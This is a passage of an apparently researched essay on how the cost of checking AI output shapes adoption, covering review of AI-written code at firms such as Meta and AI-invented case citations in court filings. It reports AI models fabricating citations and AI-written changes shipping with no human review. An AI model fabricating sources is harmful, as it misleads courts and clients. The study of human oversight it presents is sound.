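More information can also make checking harder. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The standard display listed the agent's steps, with summaries in between. Reviewers who used it missed small errors that greatly affected the result. The record was complete, but reviewers still had to read a lot to find the one bad step.

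*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested whether narrowing down the options helps people answer questions. On 122 questions where the AI was unsure, participants answered either alone or after seeing the AI's two most likely answers. Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper interprets the difference as overreliance. But if the suggestions had led people to swap right answers for wrong ones, accuracy should have fallen on the questions the AI got wrong, and it didn't. The suggestions may just have been more useful when the AI was right.

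A third method split each question into smaller ones, which people answered without seeing the AI's answers. Participants showed no sign of overreliance, but where the AI was right, they scored 25.1 points lower than those who saw its suggestions, which implies they did about 8 points worse than people with no help. Guarding against the AI's errors can therefore lower scores more than the errors do.

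### Raising the cost of a mistake

The other way to test whether people check by choice is to make errors more expensive. In their fourth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The same people accepted fewer wrong answers when paid 50 cents, even though the mazes were just as hard to check.

Higher stakes can also make people use AI less. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could ask an AI for advice before answering questions. When correct answers earned them money, they asked less often and answered correctly more often. Participants in the maze experiments didn't have this choice, because the AI's suggestion was always on the screen. When people can choose whether to use AI, higher stakes seem to cause some of the avoidance that the first version of the thesis predicts.

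Employers could target bonuses more closely at work where a person's own effort is likely to improve the result. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that used the AI's stated confidence as a guide to this. The right incentives reduced overreliance, at least within a single session. But if the AI's stated confidence is as weak a signal as in Ahuja's tests, such bonuses would often reward effort where it is unlikely to help.

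*Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2024) describes an experiment in which readers judged the accuracy of paragraphs written by people or ChatGPT and could pay for a fact-check. They were more likely to buy one if a label told them whether a person or ChatGPT had written the text. The label didn't make them trust human authors more than ChatGPT, but it did make them less confident in their own judgement. Demand for checking may therefore depend as much on people's confidence in themselves as on their trust in AI.

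### What nobody has tried with organisations

None of these experiments changed only the cost of checking and observed whether organisations adopted AI. The last maze experiment comes closest. It used a method that measures how much money people will give up to avoid mental effort, and its 76 participants valued the AI's explanations more when they were easy to understand. But the participants were individuals working for a few minutes on a task with no consequences. A firm also has to consider its clients, its insurers and the other uses of its reviewers' time.

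An experiment could give many firms the same AI system for the same kind of document, and give a randomly chosen half of them a tool that opens the relevant source passage next to each statement. The AI's answers would have to be identical in both groups, because otherwise the experiment would also change capability. The tool might make the system seem more trustworthy even if nobody used it, so researchers would have to record how often people opened the sources.

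If the effort of checking keeps firms from adopting AI, more firms should adopt the system when they have the checking tool. If that effort instead leads firms to use AI output unchecked, adoption might be the same in both groups, but firms with the tool should check more of the output and release fewer errors. Researchers would therefore need to audit finished documents from all the firms, including those that didn't adopt the system. The experiment should also run long enough for reviewers to get used to the AI being right, since that seems to make people check less.

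To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in adoption from 40% to 50%, the experiment would need almost 400 firms in each group. That is a lot for a trial, but Chen and Stratton obtained data on 718 firms from one company that sells software for tracking programmers' work. A supplier of that size could run much of the experiment by giving the checking tool to half its customers first.

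## Coding: cheap tests, fast adoption and a queue for human review

When a programmer changes software, the first checks take almost no time or effort. A compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the programming language's rules. Tests then run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If the change passes, the programmer opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections.

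Checking continues after release. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases changes in stages and watches the system's logs, so that engineers can quickly go back to the old version if something breaks. This makes a missed error much less harmful. A fault that reaches 1% of users for six minutes does a thousandth of the harm of one that reaches everyone for an hour.

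Compilers and tests make code easier to check, and reverting a change limits the damage from errors that get past the check. Few other kinds of work have both advantages, so coding should be the checking thesis's best case. But reverting can't undo a data leak, and monitoring won't reveal a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. The colleague's review also still requires expert judgment rather than a mechanical check.

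### How much code AI writes

Programmers have taken up AI quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 Stack Overflow survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. Coding agents are less widespread. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of more than 120,000 software projects had adopted them by February 2026.

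Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's October article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a colleague needed ten minutes to read an engineer's daily code in 2024, reading a day's code at the same speed would now take seven and a half hours. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review work instead of writing it line by line, but they can hardly be reading all of it as closely as they did in 2024.

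The checking thesis predicts fast adoption in coding, but so does an explanation based purely on capability, since tests also make it easier to train models on code. Differences within software might help separate the two explanations. At the company He and colleagues studied, using AI raised a developer's output of pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the rise was only 12% and could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown METR's first speed trial found in mature projects. But old code may be harder for AI to change, harder for people to check, or both, and the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

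### What the tests miss

A code change can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to check AI systems' fixes to real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests from three of these projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

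Maintainers often disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR scored the AI's work relative to that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, the adjusted score is 34 / 68, or 50%.

METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not be merged. Its averages imply a slightly better result, since maintainers would have accepted about 40% of the changes that passed, a little under 60% of the human standard.

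The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as strict with good AI work as with good human work. It also can't account for the human changes having already been through a round of review, while the AI had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what AI can do.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these failures. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Tests rarely check for these faults, which make more work for whoever has to read or alter the code later.

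The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so current models may do considerably better. The changes were also small. The human-written ones altered about 17 lines on average, and several hundred lines are harder to review. Across the models METR tested, the share of changes that maintainers would accept grew almost 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the difference shrinks to about 4 points a year, which could be due to chance, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

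### Where the extra code waits

If a person still has to judge what the tests can't, AI moves the work from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton have since extended the data in their study of coding agents. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the November version, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The study uses differences in when firms adopted agents to compare them before and after adoption.

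| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time from the start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

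The figure for finished tasks is still uncertain. The August version, with data up to March, found no significant increase and ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams approve AI-written code without really reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Woodruff now attributes the gap between 36% more pull requests and 14% more finished work to bad code that reviewers catch and send back. That may explain part of the gap, but review labour rose by about as much as the number of lines, so reviewers seem to have spent about the same effort per line as before. Much of the longer review time is probably spent waiting.

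Adding reviewers is slow, because 82.8% of reviews come from people who already know the code. Developers also may not want more review work. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review.

Review is only one of the obstacles between code and useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the effect of AI tools from first draft to finished release. In its data, a 741% increase in code written came with only a 20% increase in releases, according to LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026).

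The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other. If both contribute equally at the start and human effort stays the same, then under the standard formula even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%.

The human effort in this estimate includes both review and deciding what to build. Harjot Gill, head of the code review company CodeRabbit, said that product managers used to filter out ideas because engineering time was expensive (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Now anyone can turn an idea into code, and reviewers have to do the filtering. Demand is also a limit. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces but no increase in total use.

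Kerner also reports on a survey that CodeRabbit sponsored and LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, conducted. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit sells AI review, so it gains if firms think their human reviewers are overloaded. The survey's exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but Chen and Stratton's records of actual work make the bottleneck itself more credible.

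AI review may not shorten the queue by much. In a Microsoft survey of 2,590 developers, those who used AI review said it made their reviews faster and better. But they had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't use it, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Busier teams may be more likely to use AI review, in which case the comparison would understate its benefit.

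Firms have a strong reason to speed up review by any means available. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Approval times would fall in the same way whether reviewers got better tools or stopped reading the code.

### A firm that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

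The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and by then AI was writing about 90% of them. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show whether AI caused it.

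Human review didn't keep up with the growth in pull requests. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were opening them, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with written comments from a person also fell, from 39% to about 21%.

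The amount of human review increased, which these shares don't show. The approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025 are as follows.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| With a person's written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. In Gan's model, where review capacity is fixed, the amount of unchecked work also grows faster than output.

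He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts the change, and fewer people were reading the code. The study has no data on outages or on how hard the code is to maintain.

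More worryingly, the estimated number of bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times at April 2026 levels of AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may repair old faults that nobody had time for earlier, or new ones that AI introduced. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no records of the bugs themselves.

This company's response was closer to that of the 655 firms than it seems, even though it reviewed a smaller share of changes and their reviews took longer. At this company too, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of the same size, by the same author in the same month. They were also just as likely to get a human review. The company let a growing share of all changes through without a human reviewer, whether or not AI wrote them. Its target for merged pull requests probably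 encouraged this, because a careful review delays a merge.

### Choosing which changes a person reads

Meta reduced human review more selectively. Over a year, the amount of code in each change that people released grew by 106% and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%, which implies about three times as much code per developer. Meta attributes over 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes that someone reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

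The company's answer is RADAR, a system that releases low-risk changes without a human reviewer. For most changes that an AI agent writes, it works in these steps:

1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and sources that Meta hasn't approved. An agent's standard instructions for a type of change, for example, must have gone 60 days without causing a production incident, and people must rarely have rejected or reverted the results.
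2. A machine-learning model estimates the risk of the change. Only the safest 50% of changes can continue if they come from a source with a proven record, and only the safest 20% from others.
3. A language model reads the code. It must have a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 that the change is safe, as when it deletes unused code or adds log messages.
4. The change goes out after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

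The default limit is stricter for changes written by people, and only the safest 5% of them qualify. By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't show that it reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. In their illustration of how well the risk model works, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group is then 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it, even if the same people review both. A fair test would take changes that qualify for RADAR and randomly assign some of them to a human reviewer.

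Pressure can also influence the choice of threshold. Meta raised one limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and one of its organisations has effectively stopped using the risk score for machine-written changes and relies on the language model instead. The low rates of reverts and incidents cover the whole period, so they don't show whether the changes added later were as safe as the earlier ones.

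Colleagues also learn from one another through review. Houck notes the RADAR team's acknowledgment that less human review may mean less of this learning. The loss would be a version of the missing junior loop that Catalini and colleagues describe, and it wouldn't show up in a count of incidents.

### Why the GitHub studies seem to disagree

Several studies have examined GitHub's public record, which shows who reviewed a change, but they count different things. One finds that most pull requests from agents have no recorded review, while another finds that human review of them has risen to the normal level.

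| Study | Pull requests | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 by agents, in projects with at least 100 stars | Any recorded review, by a person or an AI | None on 61% |
| Duma and colleagues | 9,616 by agents and 5,574 by people, in the same projects | The same | None on 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged ones by agents, over time | Review by a person | The share without it fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026 |
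| *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* | 2.83 million by agents | Review by an AI | Found on 8.8% |
| *Testing with Coding Agents* | 18,375 with an agent's help and 95,759 by people, in Java projects | Time until merged | Median of 0.6 hours with an agent, 9.7 hours without |

The 61% figure comes from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). It reflects the projects as much as the agents, because in projects where both people and agents contribute, agents' work is less likely than people's to go unreviewed. The paper's counts show that a person reviewed 30% of the agents' pull requests in these projects and 31% of the people's.

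However, about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's work.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked only at merged changes and followed them into 2026. They found that the share of agents' changes with no human review fell to about the same level as for people's changes. This may be because early users of agents were unusually willing to merge unread code and later users were more careful.

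The result also depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer. If so, agents' work gets more independent review than people's, and if not, it gets less. That developer was the only person who examined the change in 40% of the agents' pull requests. The figure for people's pull requests was 21.5%. The developer's reading does count as a human check on AI output, but a project that used to have an author and a reviewer who both understood a change may now have only one such person.

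The other two studies cover many small projects, where review was never common. The median project in *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) has 3 stars and 3 contributors, so many of the fast merges are probably people accepting changes to their own software. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found few AI reviews. About 84% of the pull requests that had one were reviewed by the same product that wrote the code, which may repeat its mistakes when reviewing.

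### Does checking limit deployment, or does deployment reduce checking?

None of this suggests that slow review has kept many firms from using AI to write code. But the studies of firms mostly follow those that adopted it, so they provide little evidence about any that didn't. Among the adopters, review limits how much of the code reaches users. This is a weaker effect than in the first version of the thesis, in which the effort of checking keeps AI from being deployed.

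The evidence partly supports the second version, in which AI output goes into use unchecked. Meta and the company with the doubling target both released many more changes that no person had read. But these changes still went through automated checks, so they count as unverified deployment only if those checks can't catch the likely errors. The 655 firms spent 43% more labour on review, which fits poorly with the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that firms will deploy AI wherever it is cheaper than labour and leave costly checks undone.

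Open-source projects have more reason to keep AI output out, because a stranger can produce a pull request in minutes and leave a volunteer to check it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries who had experience of code review. Most didn't reject a change just because AI had written it. They wanted it limited in scope, with a reason and evidence of testing, and they wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. These expectations move part of the checking back to the contributor.

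Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed contributions made with AI, but 74% required a person's involvement. Newcomers may find it harder to get their contributions accepted. Another study they cite found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would otherwise have been.

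### Security flaws arrive faster than fixes

The same volunteers also receive reports of security flaws that AI has found in their software. A flaw can be quick to confirm if the report includes an input that triggers it. But the maintainer then has to work out how serious the flaw is, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Users still have to install the fix after that.

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's November article *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400 so far this year.

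Fixes have fallen far behind reports in at least one large programme. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which means about 4% were fixed. Some of the other reports may be recent, duplicates or mistaken, but maintainers have to spend time checking those too.

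Companies can pay to expand this capacity. According to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026), Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume. Microsoft can assign more paid engineers when reports increase, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used library in the evenings can't, and has to handle each new report alongside the AI-written pull requests.

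## Law: wide use where every citation must be read

Lawyers can check some AI output by reading a small sample, but they have to read other output in full and look up every source.

| Work | How a lawyer checks AI output | What the check can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read a random sample of the documents that the software rejected | Relevant documents outside the sample |
| Contract comparison | Look at each reported difference in both texts | A change in meaning that the software didn't report |
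| Research memo | Read the cases it cites | Important cases that it left out |
| Court filing | Read the cases and check every quotation, page number and fact | Important cases and facts that it left out |
| Advice to a client | Check the research, then judge whether it fits the client's situation | Bad advice that causes trouble only years later |

Checking a contract is partly mechanical, because ordinary comparison software can mark every word changed between two versions. A lawyer still has to decide which changes matter.

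### Document review: courts accept a sample

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails and files for those that bear on the dispute. Software was helping with this long before ChatGPT, in a procedure called technology-assisted review. It typically works like this:

1. Lawyers read some of the documents and mark each one as relevant or irrelevant.
2. The software learns from these marks and sorts the rest.
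3. Lawyers read the documents it selects, and their corrections improve the sorting.
4. When few new relevant documents turn up, the lawyers read a random sample of the rejected ones to estimate how many the software missed.

The main measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search found. Suppose a firm has 500,000 documents. The software selects 60,000 of them, and lawyers find that 40,000 of those are relevant. The lawyers then read 2,000 of the 440,000 rejected documents and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. This implies about 4,400 missed documents, so recall is 40,000 / 44,400, or about 90%. Because of sampling error, the true figure could plausibly be from 86% to 94%.

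The lawyers have left more than 99% of the rejected documents unread, yet they can estimate how many relevant ones they missed and defend that estimate in court. They don't know which ones they missed, and a decisive email could be among them. The estimate also assumes that they recognise a relevant document when they see one.

A federal court in New York approved computer-assisted document review in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and courts have accepted it since. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives three reasons why its performance can be measured so well. The software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

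Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, argues that AI-written documents lack all three advantages. Checking one may take as much work as writing it, each one is unique, and a single invented case in a brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of a collection. Williams concludes that statistical methods don't apply to such documents. This goes too far, because anyone can run a tool on a few hundred similar assignments and count its errors, although no one can tell from that count whether a particular brief is faulty.

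### Checking one cited case

A lawyer has to check whether each case cited in an AI-written brief exists, supports the point, and is still good law.

The first question is usually the easiest. In an example from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), an AI model attached the citation 995 F.2d 348 to a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*. The citation refers to page 348 in volume 995 of a published series of court decisions. The case on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a reader who looks it up will quickly see the error.

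Exposing an invented citation can take much longer than confirming a real one, because a case missing from one database may be in another. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that returned no result in CourtListener, a free database of US decisions. An AI checker based on Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as errors. A checker based on GPT-5 looked for other sources more often and flagged 25%.

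To check that a case supports the point it is cited for, a lawyer has to find the quoted words, confirm the page number and read enough of the decision to see what it held. In a 2025 defamation case in Pennsylvania, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for what a plaintiff must show about the defamatory words. The case is real, but it contains nothing on that point, so someone who only confirmed that it existed would have missed the error.

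Finally, a later court may have overruled the decision. Lawyers check this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and how they treated it. CourtListener doesn't have this information, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, so how easily a lawyer or litigant can check depends partly on what they can afford. The ease of checking citations also varies by country. Canada has a free database that covers all its courts, and one Canadian tribunal remarked that a simple search there is enough to confirm that a case exists.

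Even after all this, the lawyer doesn't know whether the AI left out a more important case. The brief doesn't show what is missing, so the lawyer can find it only by redoing the research, as Williams notes.

### How often the tools are wrong

*Hallucination-Free?*, published in 2025 by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, is the best-known test of commercial research tools. The tools base their answers on documents they find in a legal database, which was supposed to reduce fabrication. They still gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, according to Williams. The test covered a few products and one set of questions, and such products change often.

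In a newer test of general-purpose models, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting assignments to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They checked more than 8,000 citations. Early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document.

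These rates count only cases that don't exist or whose names don't match the citation, so the share of citations with any fault is higher. The rates aren't comparable with the Stanford figures, which are shares of answers rather than of citations. Models newer than GPT-5.1 may do better.

A small error rate per citation can still produce a large error rate per brief. If errors were independent, 22% of briefs with 20 citations would contain at least one invented case at the lower rate, and 74% would at the higher rate. Errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower both figures.

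AI can help find these errors, but not yet well enough to replace the lawyer's reading. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search for them.

| AI checker | Errors caught, per 100 | False alarms raised while doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent | 84 | about 120 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | about 20 |

The GPT-5 agent caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented cases, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Half of the brief excerpts contained planted errors. Errors would be rarer in a careful lawyer's brief, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, all written before ChatGPT.

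### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It listed about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data.

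People without a lawyer account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Of the entries involving lawyers, 158 record a sum above $1, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. The sums include both fines and fee awards.

The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented cases. Charlotin lists only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI, so an invented case that nobody noticed isn't included. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate either, but the number is probably large. Williams cites a study in which detection software flagged AI-written text in about 18% of sampled federal civil complaints from 2026, up from 1% in 2023.

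Several recent cases involve large firms with the money and staff to check. Sullivan & Cromwell's faulty bankruptcy motion was an emergency filing. The firm told the judge that its lawyers hadn't followed its AI policy and that a second review had also missed the errors, according to Hoodline (2026). The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. In Britain, Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors faced referral to the profession's regulator in May, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026).

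In Delaware, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger used AI to revise a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd* and didn't verify the citations. Opposing counsel told the court in January that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. The firm's side filed a correction the next day, but it only removed the quotation marks and left the false descriptions of the cases in place (Brinsa, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, 2026). The court later fined the lawyer $2,500 but didn't penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

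In both American cases, the other side did the checking that the author had skipped or done badly. Sometimes the court does it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers after the court discovered invented authorities. *AI Debt*, a May 2026 paper, uses its title for this kind of burden, which the person who saves time on drafting passes on to judges, clients and colleagues.

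Courts can make lawyers pay for the work of uncovering their false citations. In October, a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case by ruling against that lawyer's side as a sanction.

### What lawyers must check

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), lawyers must have a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and can't do. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

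Later court rules are stricter about filings. A New York policy that took effect in June 2026 includes a model rule that judges may use. Under this rule, anyone who files a document written with AI must review it carefully and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated cases or statutes, and their signature certifies the review. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a Florida rule requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special AI certificate but decided against it. Lawyers there are still responsible for what they sign.

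Williams lists what a lawyer can do when checking is expensive:

- turn down the task;
- do it without AI;
- use AI only for the parts that are easy to check;
- use AI and check everything, even if that means redoing the work;
- check what is feasible, accept the remaining risk and sign.

The last option may expose the lawyer to liability. Relying on AI output with no review at all breaches the duty.

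These rules work best against invented cases, which a lawyer can catch by looking them up. They work less well where a lawyer has to decide how much checking is enough, because that requires error rates for the particular tool and task, which mostly don't exist. Firms often respond by writing a policy. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case, the firm had a written rule that its lawyers must independently verify AI output, but one lawyer filed invented material anyway.

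### Does checking cancel the saving?

Yuvaraj (2025), a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that AI's net value to lawyers will often be negligible, because any gain in efficiency will bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand. One reason for this checking is that lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court, so they can't tolerate a few errors as another business might. Another is that mistakes do more harm to clients the more lawyers trust AI, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Lawyers should weigh possible reputational cost of AI use*.

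Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a detailed reply to Yuvaraj, objects that lawyers already check everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. It argues that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing, even with the checking. It also criticises Yuvaraj for having no data on how long checking takes, for judging AI by general-purpose chatbots that nobody should use for legal research, and for ignoring how often people make mistakes. It adds that many litigators have long cited cases they never read.

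A commenter on the site answered that invented cases create a new kind of work, because someone who researches in the traditional way finds only real cases and never has to spend an hour proving that one doesn't exist. The commenter also noted that many lawyers use general-purpose chatbots for research, whether or not they should.

Leigh Vickery of Level Legal argues in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that how much AI saves depends on the task, because low-stakes tasks need little checking and core legal work needs a lot.

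The disagreement is partly about what to compare the checking with. Suppose a research memo takes ten hours by hand: two to find the cases, five to read them and three to write. If AI finds the cases and writes the memo, the lawyer still has to spend five hours reading. AI therefore saves at most half the time, less any time spent on invented or irrelevant cases. A careful lawyer would have spent the five hours reading anyway, so they are extra work only for a lawyer who used to cite cases without reading them.

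With these numbers, AI is worth using unless its mistakes take more than five hours to sort out. Yuvaraj's conclusion would hold only if checking took longer whenever AI got faster, and there is no obvious reason why it should. If the AI wrote the memo in one minute instead of ten, the lawyer would still have the same cases to read. There is a stronger case for Yuvaraj's prediction that savings will be much smaller than drafting speeds suggest. The law students in the trial described earlier did gain a lot from AI, but they were not accountable to a court.

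### Why lawyers use AI for research anyway

Lawyers use AI widely even where checking its output takes a lot of work. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, half of the workers who research the law used AI to do so. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports on 506 lawyers, of whom 395 worked at law firms. Seventy percent of the firm lawyers used AI at least weekly. Legal research was among the four most common uses, along with correspondence, creating documents and summarising them. In a random-sample survey that Williams cites, 30% of the 112 federal judges who responded also used AI for legal research.

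Legal AI tools are now standard at the largest firms. All 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that answered a question about their technology said they used AI made for legal work, according to Bloomberg's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026).

The first version of the thesis, in its simple form, therefore fails for legal research, where AI is used even though checking its output takes a lot of effort. The thesis holds up better if we compare the effort of checking with the effort of doing the work by hand. A lawyer who uses AI to find cases and then reads them does little more work than one who finds them by hand.

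The adoption figures don't show how many lawyers read every citation, and firms' controls are often weak. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, in which 43% said their firm had no AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said it had a written, enforced policy.

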